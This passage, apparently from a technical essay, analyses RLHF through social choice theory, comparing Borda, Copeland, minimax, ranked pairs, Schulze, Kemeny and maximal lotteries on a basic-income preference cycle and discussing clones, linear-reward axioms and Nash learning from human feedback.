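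The scores do not reliably measure average satisfaction, though. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited comparisons, no method can reliably recover the annotators' average reward. Suppose both annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise. If one has a reward gap of 10 in favour of a response and the other has a gap of 1 against it, the response wins about 63% of comparisons. It wins the same share if both have a gap of 0.55 in its favour, so the comparisons look identical even though the average gap is 4.5 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

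### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that this is common in prominent deployments, where developers treat the minority labels as noise. Training this way changes the voting rule to Copeland's. In the equation above, every P(y ≻ z) becomes 1 if a majority prefers y and 0 otherwise, so the right side counts the responses that y beats, and Copeland's rule ranks responses by this count. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) derive the Borda and Copeland results in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* from a single lemma, which requires every pair to have the same total weight.

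In the example, y2 and y3 tie for the most wins, so the fit gives them the same score and training preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the starting model. Because a majority label doesn't distinguish a 60% win from a unanimous one, the fit also gives y1 and y4 the same score, even though y4 is an inferior copy of another response.

Majority labels have the advantage that a Condorcet winner always comes first, because it beats every other response. More generally, every member of the Smith set has more wins than any response outside it, so the fitted scores rank the whole set above all other responses.

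Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice. They argue that in typical datasets only one person labels each pair, so every recorded preference probability is 0 or 1 and ordinary RLHF is the same as Copeland's rule. This is correct about the recorded labels, but each "majority" is one person. If one randomly chosen annotator judged each pair in the example, the labels for y1, y2 and y3 would match all three true majorities only 29% of the time. If the same person ranked all the responses to a prompt consistently, the labels would never form a cycle, even if the population's majority preferences did. The theorem therefore guarantees that RLHF finds the Condorcet winner of the labels, which may not be the Condorcet winner of the population.

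### What no score can do

With either way of labelling, a scalar reward cannot agree with every majority in a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a scalar reward can agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. The result covers any assignment of numbers, whether or not it follows the Bradley–Terry model.

No scalar reward can agree with every majority when there is a cycle, because each response in the cycle would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, some response beats all the others. We can give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest, which also contain no cycle. The resulting scores agree with every majority.

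RLHF doesn't always find such scores when they exist. In an example by Liu and colleagues, two labelers rank three responses y1, y2, y3 (different from those in the basic-income example), and three labelers rank them y3, y1, y2. There is no cycle. Three of the five labelers rank y3 first, so it is the Condorcet winner, with 60% against each of the others. But its Borda total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while y1's is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, because everybody prefers y1 to y2. RLHF therefore ranks y1 first, and with a small enough τ the model nearly always produces it.

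These problems need different remedies. Majority labels would give y3 the top score in the five-labeler case, but in a true cycle they would only change which majority the developer overrules.

### Four rules that use margins

Voting theorists have developed many other ways to choose a winner from a cycle. Four well-known ones take the size of each majority into account. In the basic-income example, the margins are:

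| Majority preference | Margin |
|---|---|
| y3 over y4, and each of y1 to y4 over y5 | 1.00 |
| y2 over y3, and y2 over y4 | 0.44 |
| y1 over y2 | 0.36 |
| y3 over y1, and y4 over y1 | 0.20 |

**Minimax** picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest. Response y1 loses by at most 0.20, y2 by 0.36, y3 by 0.44, and y4 and y5 by 1.00, so y1 wins. This choice minimises the largest share of annotators who prefer any single alternative to the winner, here 60%.

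**Ranked pairs**, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, goes through the majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, it accepts all the unanimous preferences, then y2 over y3 and y4, then y1 over y2. It rejects y3 over y1, because the accepted preferences already place y1 above y2 and y2 above y3, and rejects y4 over y1 for the same reason. The final ranking is y1, y2, y3, y4, y5.

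**Schulze's rule** uses the same chain strengths as Split Cycle. One response ranks above another if its strongest chain of majority wins to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. Response y1 ranks above y3 because y1's chain to y3 through y2 (0.36) is stronger than y3's direct win over y1 (0.20). By the same comparison, y1 ranks above y2 and y4, and y5 has no chain to any other response. Schulze's rule therefore picks y1 and produces the same ranking as ranked pairs.

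**Kemeny's rule** picks the ranking of the responses that minimizes the average number of pairs an annotator would put in the opposite order. The best ranking is y2, y3, y4, y1, y5, with an average of 2.04 pairs. A ranking that starts with y1 is a close second, with 2.08.

Kemeny's rule differs from minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze, which never add margins together, because it adds up the margins of all the majorities a ranking overrules. Putting y2 first overrules the majority for y1 over y2, which has a margin of 0.36. Putting y1 first overrules two majorities, for y3 over y1 and for y4 over y1, with margins of 0.20 each, so Kemeny's rule gives a total of 0.40.

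Kemeny's rule has a statistical justification that suits factual questions. If there is one true ranking, and annotators judge each pair correctly with the same probability above one half, independently of their other judgements, then the Kemeny ranking is the one most likely to be true. However, the rule is slow to compute. The number of possible rankings grows from 120 for five responses to more than 3.6 million for ten, and no known algorithm is fast in every case. The other three rules take polynomial time.

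The example also shows how much depends on one poor response. Nobody prefers y4 to y3, but without y4 the results would be quite different:

| Rule | Winner | Winner without y4 | Smith-consistent | Independent of clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (standard RLHF) | y3 | y1 | No | No |
| Copeland (majority labels) | y2 and y3 tie | y1, y2 and y3 tie | Yes | No |
| Minimax | y1 | y1 | No | No |
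| Ranked pairs | y1 | y1 | Yes | Yes |
| Schulze | y1 | y1 | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny | y2 | y1 | Yes | No |

Without y4, five of the six rules pick y1 and Copeland's rule returns a three-way tie. Most of the differences in how the rules break this cycle therefore come from how they handle the redundant response y4.

The rules agree on y1 because it is the favourite of the largest group, group A with 40%. When three groups hold the three rankings of a Condorcet cycle, each option loses only one comparison, by a margin of 1 minus twice the share of the group that ranks it first, so the largest group's favourite has the smallest defeat. In a three-group cycle, discarding the weakest majority therefore picks the same winner as counting first choices.

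### Restricting a rule to the Smith set

The five-labeler case shows that Borda can select a response outside the Smith set, since that set contains only the Condorcet winner. Minimax can do the same. Suppose a fourth option, d, is added to Condorcet's example with three equal groups, and 49% of each group ranks d first while 51% ranks it last. Option d loses to each of a, b and c, so the Smith set is {a, b, c}. But minimax picks d, because d loses by only 0.02 each time, while a, b and c each lose once by 0.33.

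Kemeny's rule always chooses a winner from the Smith set. If a ranking placed an outsider above a member of the set, some outsider would stand directly above a member, and swapping the two would reduce the ranking's disagreement with the voters, because a majority prefers the member. Ranked pairs and Schulze also always choose from the Smith set, for the same reason as Split Cycle.

A developer can make any rule Smith-consistent by deleting every option outside the Smith set and applying the rule to those that remain. In the five-labeler case, only the Condorcet winner remains, so even Borda selects it. In the example with a, b, c and d, the deletion removes d, and minimax then returns a three-way tie between a, b and c.

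In the basic-income example, the repair doesn't change the winner, because deleting y5 lowers each of the other Borda totals by 1.00 and y3 still has the highest. Recalculating Borda on one of the smaller sets, {y1, y2, y3}, makes y1 the winner with a total of 1.08, against 1.04 for y2 and 0.88 for y3. But a developer who kept the original totals and picked the highest-scoring member of the smaller set would still get y3, so a composite rule has to specify whether to recalculate.

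Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends partly on how reliable the majorities are. In a sample of 400 annotators, an option that 51% of the population rejects would appear to have majority support about a third of the time. In the four-option case, an error like that could bring d back into the Smith set. Defenders of minimax can also argue that d is not an absurd choice, since only 51% of people prefer any particular alternative to it, while a, b and c each lose to one alternative by 67%. The case for the restriction is that a majority would prefer any other option to d.

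### Near-duplicates and reward learning

A Borda score depends on which alternatives are in the pool. Suppose the pool contains y1, y2, y3 and y5, but not y4. The Borda totals are 2.08, 2.04, 1.88 and 0, so y1 leads. Now add a paraphrase of y3 that annotators like exactly as much as the original. The totals become 2.48 for y1, 2.76 for y2 and 2.38 for each version of y3. This puts y2 ahead, although no annotator's preferences have changed and the paraphrase adds no new content. Adding the paraphrase helps y2 more than y1 because 72% of annotators prefer y2 to y3, a blunt yes, while only 40% prefer y1 to y3.

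Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward fitting has this weakness. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, when someone adds a response very close to an existing one, the two receive nearly the same reward and the rewards of all existing responses barely change. To achieve this, they weight the fit. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Responses in a crowded region therefore share the influence that a lone response would have had. If y3 and its paraphrase each receive half of y3's original weight, y1 regains the lead.

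An experiment tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators. Adding cloned answers to the dataset changed the standard reward significantly more than the weighted one. This supports the theory, although one prompt with simulated annotators is a small test.

The weighted method needs a measure of distance between responses, as Halpern and colleagues point out, so the developer still has to decide when two texts count as close. It also assumes that preferences change little between nearby texts. Response y4 violates this assumption because it differs from y3 only in lacking citations, yet every annotator prefers y3. Even if y3 and y4 split one response's weight, y3 keeps the lead in the full example because its unanimous win over y4 still counts.

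Ranked pairs and Schulze need no measure of distance, but they protect only against clones in the strict sense that Split Cycle uses. A paraphrase that a few people like much less than the original may not qualify as a clone.

### When the reward must depend on features

The Borda result assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, which lets it score responses that nobody has judged but also limits the rankings it can produce. Suppose the only feature were how firmly a response commits to an answer, with 0 for y1, 1 for y2 and 2 for y3. A linear reward multiplies this number by a constant, so it can rank the responses y1, y2, y3 or y3, y2, y1, but it can never put y2 first.

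Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested linear rewards with any number of features against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everybody prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking that a linear reward can produce, the fitted reward must produce it. When scores are unrestricted, Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies Pareto optimality, because a response that everybody prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. But Ge and colleagues proved that linear rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with a broad class of other convex losses, can violate both axioms, even if each annotator's own preferences follow a linear reward.

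A fit can, surprisingly, go against a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* offers an explanation that needs only one annotator and three responses. The following numbers match its construction. Each response has two features, with a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator puts a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and 1 on the second, so the values are 0.1 for a, 0.009 for c and 0 for b. The annotator therefore prefers a to c and c to b.

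When we fit a linear reward whose weight vector must have length 1, the loss depends almost entirely on separating a from b and c, because b and c are almost in the same place. The best weights therefore lie almost entirely on the first feature and give c a reward of about −0.01, below b's 0, even though the only annotator prefers c to b. With several annotators, disagreement about some pairs can make the fitted reward misorder a pair that everyone ranks the same way. This can happen without an explicit limit on length, because large scores incur heavy losses wherever people disagree.

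The same paper proves that more flexible rewards can have the same problem. Both axioms can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. For linear rewards, the paper proves that Pareto optimality holds under suitable assumptions if the data are controlled so that the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Real comparison data will rarely meet this condition, and majority consistency can fail even when they do.

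Ge and colleagues also considered majority labels, which restore majority consistency, but they prove that any linear rule that uses only majority directions can violate Pareto optimality. Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it picks the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both majority consistency and Pareto optimality if every annotator's ranking is itself linear.

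*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that proviso. It adds a separate correction, or slack, to each response's linear reward, then finds the smallest total slack that lets the rewards satisfy the axioms by a fixed margin. In the one-feature case, a large enough correction to y2 would put it first. Corrections can produce any ranking, so the axioms can always be satisfied in this relaxed sense. The smallest total slack measures how far the preferences are from what the features can express.

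A cycle would make the requirements contradictory, so the method first discards some majority preferences. It lists the responses from fewest majority losses to most, and drops every preference for a response lower in the list over one higher up. Nasipuri and colleagues call this the CopperSmith algorithm, after the computer scientist Don Coppersmith, though it doesn't compute the Smith set. They prove that it never drops a unanimous preference and that a Condorcet winner always gets the highest reward. By the same reasoning, if there are no ties, the corrected rewards put the whole Smith set above everything else, because its members have fewer losses than outsiders.

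In the basic-income example, y2 and y3 have one loss each, y1 and y4 have two, and y5 has four. If the list is y2, y3, y4, y1, y5, the algorithm drops only the preference for y1 over y2, and the remaining requirements put y2 first. If y3 comes before y2 in the list, the algorithm also drops the preference for y2 over y3, so either of them could end up first. y1 cannot win under any order of the tied responses. The method therefore resolves the cycle much as Copeland's rule does, and the result can depend on an arbitrary ordering of tied responses.

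The corrections also apply only to responses in the training data, so a developer can use only the linear part on new responses, and it can still violate the axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second version that also penalises violations by the linear part. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements for people who disagree, with five people ranking four statements on each question. In samples of 500 questions, the linear part reversed 1.4% of the preferences that the method had kept, compared with 17.5% for a linear Bradley–Terry reward. For unanimous preferences, the figures were 0.4% and 2.2%.

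This is a large improvement, but the comparison favours the new method. It uses the same preferences that the method fits directly, after removing those that conflict in cycles, whereas Bradley–Terry fitting optimises a different objective. The test also measures agreement with observed preferences, not how well either reward predicts preferences about new responses.

### Whether a rule should name a winner at all

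All these rules break the cycle in the basic-income example by using some asymmetry in it. The main argument for returning a set concerns cycles with no such asymmetry.

When equal thirds of a population hold Condorcet's rankings abc, bca and cab, no rule that names exactly one winner can treat both options and people equally. If the rule picks a, and we rename the options so that a becomes b, b becomes c and c becomes a, then treating options equally requires it to pick b. But the renaming turns abc into bca, bca into cab and cab into abc, so the population still holds the same three rankings in equal thirds, and only the people who hold each one have changed. Treating people equally therefore requires the rule to pick a again. Starting with b or c leads to the same contradiction.

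Xiao and colleagues argue for a similar conclusion, that a fair policy must choose each of the three options with probability one third. But their argument swaps only two of the options, which reverses the cycle. Rotating all three, as above, avoids this problem.

The argument is valid, but it rules out a single winner only when the preferences are perfectly symmetric, and with thousands of annotators the groups will almost never be exactly equal. If they are 34%, 33% and 33%, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all have a unique winner and treat everyone equally. But with 300 annotators, the standard error of each share is nearly three percentage points, which is too large to tell which group is the largest in the population. Returning several options when the evidence is this close avoids treating sampling error as a public preference. This is a better practical reason for using sets than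 exact symmetry, but it applies only to close cases, not to every cycle.

A deployed model must still give the user one answer. If the developer's target for a question such as whether a basic income would help the economy is the set {y1, y2, y3}, something else has to determine which of the three the user sees.

RLHF shows what can happen when nobody makes that decision. In a perfectly symmetric cycle, all three Borda scores are equal, so the reward model gives all three responses the same reward, as the argument requires. Training then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the starting model produced response a in 70% of conversations and each of the others in 15%, the trained model does too. The outcome depends on the starting model's probabilities, which no annotator voted for. Returning a set without a rule for choosing from it has the same effect, and it conflicts with Conitzer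 and colleagues' case for deciding openly how to combine preferences.

Postponing the choice can still be useful if the developer then makes it on other grounds. One of y1, y2 and y3 may be more accurate even if preferences don't favour any of them, or the model could ask the user whether they want a verdict. A developer who is given a set can see which options the preferences leave open to such considerations, but can't tell from a single winner that there was anything left to decide. If no other consideration applies, the developer can draw the answer at random with chosen probabilities. This treats the options in a symmetric cycle equally and still gives every user an answer.

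## Lotteries: choosing a distribution over the cycle

A developer who draws the answer at random needs a rule for setting the probabilities. One simple rule sets each response's probability to its share of first choices. In the basic-income example, this gives y1 40%, y2 32% and y3 28%. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship, because it has the same effect as picking one person at random and using their favourite. Another rule, the maximal lottery, extends majority rule from single responses to probability distributions. It gives y1 44%, y2 20% and y3 36%. Both rules give y4 and y5 zero probability.

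In 1965, the mathematician Germain Kreweras published an early version of the maximal lottery that used only the direction of each majority. Peter Fishburn proposed the lottery independently in 1984, studied it in more detail and allowed the size of each majority to count as well. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have since reinvented it several times.

### A game with majority margins as payoffs

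The maximal lottery comes from a variant of the game behind the bipartisan set. Two players still each secretly name a response, but a win now earns its majority margin instead of one point. If the first player names y and the second names y′, the first scores m(y, y′), the margin of y over y′, and the second scores −m(y, y′). The game is zero-sum because the two scores always add up to zero, and symmetric because both players have the same options and swapping their choices swaps their scores.

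Either player may choose at random. If the first draws from a distribution p and the second from a distribution q, the first receives on average

M(p, q) = Σ p(y) q(y′) m(y, y′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. A maximal lottery is a distribution p for which M(p, q) is at least zero whatever q is. It is enough to check this when q always names the same response, because the result for any other q is an average of those cases. When both players use a maximal lottery, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

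A maximal lottery always exists, even when no single response is best. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that each player in a finite zero-sum game has a way of randomising that guarantees the value of the game. In a symmetric game this value is zero, because the players are in the same position and cannot both expect to gain. Linear programming finds a maximal lottery efficiently, and the lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd.

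In the basic-income example, suppose annotators compare draws from the maximal lottery with the output of a model that always gives y1. In 44% of cases the two responses are identical, which counts as an even split. In 20% the lottery gives y2, which 32% of annotators prefer to y1, and in 36% it gives y3, which 60% prefer to y1. On average, the lottery's response is preferred exactly 50% of the time, so no majority favors always giving y1 over the lottery. But this holds only on average, because for every response the lottery can give, a majority still prefers another.

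### The lottery for a three-way cycle

Suppose y1 beats y2 by a margin u, y2 beats y3 by v, and y3 beats y1 by w. A lottery with probabilities p1, p2 and p3 is maximal if it loses to none of the three responses:

- Against y1: w·p3 − u·p2 ≥ 0
- Against y2: u·p1 − v·p3 ≥ 0
- Against y3: v·p2 − w·p1 ≥ 0

None of the probabilities can be zero. If p1 were zero, for example, the second condition would make p3 zero, and the first would then make p2 zero too. Now multiply the three left-hand sides by p1, p2 and p3 respectively, and add them. All the terms cancel, so the total is zero. Since none of the three products is negative, each must be zero, and every condition holds with equality. It follows that

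p1 : p2 : p3 = v : w : u

so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

In the example, the margin is 0.44 between y2 and y3, 0.20 between y3 and y1, and 0.36 between y1 and y2. These add up to 1, so they are the probabilities of y1, y2 and y3, respectively. This lottery beats y4 by 0.36 on average and y5 by 1.00, so any lottery that gives either of them some probability loses to it.

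The lottery's probabilities do not follow first-choice shares. Response y2 is the favourite of 32% of annotators but gets a probability of only 20%, while y3 is the favourite of the smallest group, 28%, and gets 36%. This happens because, within the cycle, y2 helps only against an opponent who names y3. Since y3 beats y1 by just 0.20, a small probability of y2 is enough to keep the opponent from gaining by naming y3.

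A response can also gain supporters without gaining probability. If 2% of all annotators moved from group B to group A, the groups would be 42%, 30% and 28%, and the lottery would give y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 44%, 16% and 40%. The annotators who moved now rank y1 first, but y1's probability stays at 44% and y3's rises by four points. The probabilities therefore do not measure how many people favour each response.

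### Two axioms that single out the rule

The main theoretical argument for these probabilities comes from *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), which proves that the maximal lottery is the only rule that satisfies two consistency axioms under some mild background conditions, one of which is that the rule nearly always returns a single lottery.

The first axiom, population-consistency, requires that if two groups of people separately lead to the same lottery, the merged group must lead to it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the merged group's margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that is unbeaten in both groups is also unbeaten in the merged group.

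The Smith set fails the corresponding test for sets. Suppose 30 people form Condorcet's cycle over a, b and c, with ten people holding each ranking. Of another 100 people, 51 rank the options a, c, b and 49 rank them c, b, a. The Smith set is {a, b, c} for the first group and {a} for the second, so a is acceptable in both. But in the merged group, c beats a by 8 votes and b by 90, so the Smith set is {c}. The maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance in the first group and selects a for certain in the second. Because these lotteries differ, the axiom does not apply to the merged group and the maximal lottery avoids the contradiction.

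The second axiom extends composition-consistency from sets to lotteries. Clones, which are next to each other in everybody's ranking, must together receive the probability that one of them would receive alone. The rule must then divide that probability among them as it would if they were the only options. The clones y3 and y4 together receive 36%, all of which goes to y3. Deleting y4 therefore leaves the lottery unchanged, although it changes the Borda winner.

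Random dictatorship satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of y3 that groups A and B like slightly more than the original and group C likes slightly less. Random dictatorship still gives the original 28% and the paraphrase nothing, because only group C ranks either one first. But it would give the paraphrase 72% if the two were the only options. The maximal lottery gives the paraphrase all of y3's 36%, because a majority prefers it to the original.

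Composition-consistency also rules out dividing probability between two options in proportion to their support. Suppose some people rank three options a, b, c and the rest rank them c, b, a. If the rule treats options alike, let g be the probability that the second group's choice receives in a contest between any two of them. Options a and b are next to each other in both rankings, so c must receive g, as it would against either of them alone. Options b and c are also next to each other, so together they must receive g, and c must receive a fraction g of that, or g². The two values for c are equal only if g is 0 or 1.

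With two responses, the maximal lottery is majority rule, so a response that 51% prefer gets a probability of 100%. Brandl and colleagues cite work by Fishburn and Gehrlein, who found that majority rule gives voters higher expected satisfaction than a proportional lottery when there are two options. That may be a good reason to accept majority rule here, but a maximal lottery still protects minorities only when majorities conflict.

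The original theorem described populations by the share of people with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended it to finite numbers of voters and showed that the theorem requires an unlimited supply of options. With a finite supply of at least five options, some other rules also satisfy both axioms, but the lotteries they return are still approximately maximal. This matters little for language models, which can produce an enormous number of different responses.

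### Near-copies, false reports and average satisfaction

The protection against clones applies only when the options are next to each other in every ranking. Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. For example, suppose 51% prefer a to b, so the lottery always picks a. Now add a near-copy of b that beats a with 51% and loses to b with 51%. The three options form a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery now picks each with probability one third. Only a few people need to judge the copy differently from b for this to happen, and rewording an option can easily change that many judgments.

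The maximal lottery can also be manipulated. A theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that random dictatorship is the only lottery rule that never rewards an individual for lying and never selects a Pareto-dominated option. Group A can shrink the Smith set to {y2} by falsely ranking y2 above y1. Under the maximal lottery, this lie raises y2's probability from 20% to 100%. If members of group A value y1 at 1 and y3 at 0, they gain from the lie when they value y2 at more than 0.55. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would only move their own 40% of the probability from their favourite to their second choice. However, Brandl and colleagues note that nobody can manipulate the maximal lottery when the honest preferences have a Condorcet winner.

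In return, the maximal lottery offers a guarantee about average satisfaction. Suppose each annotator's reward for each response lies between 0 and 1, and annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise. A parameter η multiplies the reward gaps, so when η is large, annotators nearly always choose the response with the higher reward. A policy's distortion is the highest achievable average reward divided by the policy's own average reward, in the worst case consistent with the preference probabilities. Halpern and colleagues report that, for large η, the maximal lottery's distortion is at most about η/2, and that no rule given only one comparison per annotator has a better worst case. Always choosing the Borda winner, as RLHF does without its penalty, has a distortion of at least about η. The bounds grow with η because nearly noiseless choices reveal little about how strongly people feel. Because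 these bounds concern worst cases, they don't show that the lottery satisfies people more on typical prompts.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A training method called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, has the same solution. It uses a preference model instead of a reward model and trains a policy π to compete with an opposing policy π′. Each produces a response, and π tries to maximise the probability that people prefer its response. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, NLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the smallest value π′ can force on

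Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′)

where two identical responses count as an even split. Each preference probability equals one half plus half the margin, so this sum equals ½ + ½M(π, π′). Adding a constant and halving the payoffs don't change which policy is best. For each prompt, the solution is therefore the maximal lottery. The penalty that developers use in practice changes this solution.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the equivalence still holds when some people are indifferent, as long as each indifferent person counts as half a vote for each response. Data from forced choices meet this condition if indifferent annotators choose at random. If they tend to choose whichever response appears first, the condition fails unless developers randomise the order.

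They also tested the equivalence on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, which they trained to name a favourite colour from red, green and blue. Each training set contained 2,048 synthetic comparisons. When the simulated population formed Condorcet's cycle, a method from the NLHF family converged to about 33% for each colour, while RLHF converged to a single colour. This result alone doesn't show that the NLHF method learned the maximal lottery, because the first-choice shares were also one third each.

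The two rules give different results for another of their populations. It has the same pattern of preferences as the five-labeler case, with blue as the Condorcet winner and red as the Borda winner. Matching first-choice shares would give blue a probability of 60%, but the NLHF-type method gave it close to 100%, as the maximal lottery requires. RLHF chose red. The experiments confirm the theory for one-word answers to one prompt, which is much easier than learning a distribution over long responses.

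### Which responses receive probability

Liu and colleagues prove that NLHF without a penalty gives probability only to members of the Smith set. They suppose that a maximal lottery p gives some probability to responses outside the set, then construct an opponent that beats it. If p gives all its probability to responses outside the set, the opponent can choose any member of the set and win every time. Otherwise, the opponent can draw from p and redraw whenever the result falls outside the set. When p produces a member of the set, both players are drawing from the same distribution, so they tie on average. When p produces a response outside the set, the opponent wins. So p loses on average and cannot be a maximal lottery.

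They also prove that, without ties, the solution mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, always giving it beats any lottery that sometimes gives another response, so the only maximal lottery always gives the Condorcet winner. Conversely, if a maximal lottery always gives the same response, no other response beats that one. Without ties, it must then beat every other response, so it is a Condorcet winner.

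A mixed solution must include at least three responses. If it had only two, an opponent could always name the stronger one and win on average. When the Smith set has exactly three members, all three receive positive probability, as derived earlier for a three-way cycle.

Larger Smith sets can have members that receive nothing. In a counterexample by Liu and colleagues, every majority among four responses is two thirds. Call the responses a, b, c and d:

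| Response | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | b |
| b | c, d |
| c | a, d |
| d | a |

All four responses are in the Smith set because the majorities form a loop from a to b to c to d and back to a. But the only equilibrium gives a, b and c one third each and d nothing. Against this lottery, d beats a but loses to b and c, so it loses by one ninth on average. The majorities go in the same directions as those among y1 to y4 in the basic-income example, but there everybody prefers y3 to y4, whereas here a third of people prefer d to c. A response can therefore get zero probability without being Pareto-dominated.

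The sizes of the majorities also affect which member of the cycle gets no probability. Suppose d beats a and b beats c with 65% majorities, while the other four majorities are 55%. The lottery then gives 20% to a, 60% to b, 20% to d and nothing to c. The uncovered set excludes d, because c beats d and everything that d beats, so the maximal lottery can include a response that the uncovered set excludes. In simulations by Brandt and Seedig with up to 30 options, cited by Brandl and colleagues, maximal lotteries gave probability to fewer than four options on average.

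### Changing the payoffs

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked which of these properties still hold if the game uses other payoffs. They apply a function Ψ to each preference probability, so a policy that produces y against y′ receives Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)). NLHF corresponds to Ψ(t) = t. This matters in practice because a learned preference model only approximates the true probabilities, and Ψ can represent a systematic distortion in its estimates.

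The following conditions are necessary and sufficient. All assume no ties, and the last two also assume that Ψ is continuous at one half.

| Property of the solution | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Gives the Condorcet winner for certain if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| Does this, and mixes responses if there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
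| Gives probability only to members of the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |

The condition for selecting a Condorcet winner is weak, since payoffs don't have to rise with the size of the majority. A policy that always gives the winner receives at least Ψ(1/2), whatever the opponent does. Any other policy sometimes gives a losing response, so an opponent who always gives the winner can keep that policy's payoff below Ψ(1/2).

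Under the condition for mixing, a policy that copies its opponent's distribution gets an average payoff of at least Ψ(1/2). Each pair of responses then comes up equally often in both orders, and the two payoffs average at least Ψ(1/2). If there is no Condorcet winner, a policy that always gives the same response does worse, because the opponent can choose a response that beats it.

Staying inside the Smith set requires more, because wins and losses must balance exactly. Suppose that Ψ gives the ordinary margin for a win but doubles the margin for a loss. Three responses form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, and each beats a fourth response with 51%. If the opponent draws evenly from the cycle, a response from the cycle is equally likely to tie, gain 1/3 or lose 2/3, so its average payoff is −1/9. The fourth response always loses, but its payoff is only −0.04. The equilibrium policy therefore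 always gives the fourth response, which is the only one outside the Smith set.

Doubling wins instead of losses causes a different failure, in which the policy can give probability to responses outside the Smith set. Suppose there are two cycles of three responses with two-thirds majorities, and every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one with a 51% majority. Only the upper cycle is then in the Smith set. The policy now gains 1/9 on average when both players draw evenly from the same cycle, so the opponent sometimes draws from the lower cycle to avoid this, and the policy must sometimes do the same. In equilibrium, the policy gives the lower cycle a probability of about 35%.

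Both failures disappear if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2). Subtracting the constant Ψ(1/2) from every payoff then makes the payoff for a win the negative of the payoff for the matching loss. The game becomes symmetric and zero-sum, so the proof used for margins also shows that the solution stays inside the Smith set here.

Log-odds payoffs, Ψ(t) = log(t / (1−t)), meet this condition. They are zero at one half and negative below it, and swapping t and 1−t only reverses the sign. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in reward between the two responses. The opponent's choice then doesn't affect which response is best for the policy, so the game reduces to maximising average reward, as in RLHF without a penalty. If preferences form a cycle, the log-odds game mixes responses, while RLHF still picks the one with the highest fitted score. The problem with RLHF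 is that it reduces each response to a single score, since log-odds themselves are compatible with a cycle.

The condition still allows very different probabilities. In the basic-income example, four suitable payoffs give these results:

| Payoff | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Majority margin (NLHF) | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Log-odds | 45% | 19% | 36% |
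| Cube of the margin | 61% | 6% | 33% |

Unanimous preferences have infinite log-odds, so the developer would have to cap them, but the cap doesn't affect this result. All four lotteries stay inside the Smith set, so Smith-consistency gives no reason to prefer one to another. Population-consistency does give a reason, because Brandl and colleagues show that cubing the margins violates it. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth Ψ can reliably make the solution match a chosen set of proportions.

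The no-tie assumption matters because a response that nothing beats may still tie with others. Suppose again that group A made up 50% of the annotators, with group B at 27% and group C at 23%. Then y1 would tie with y3 and so would not be a Condorcet winner, but always giving y1 would be a maximal lottery, as would any mixture that gave y1 at least 54% of the time and y3 the rest. Shi and colleagues defend the assumption partly by arguing that more precise comparisons can resolve any tie. But near-ties cause a similar problem. The lottery gives y1 about 54% of the time and y3 about 46% when group A is just below 50%, but it always gives y1 when group A is just above 50%. A small sampling error could therefore determine whether the model mixes its answers.

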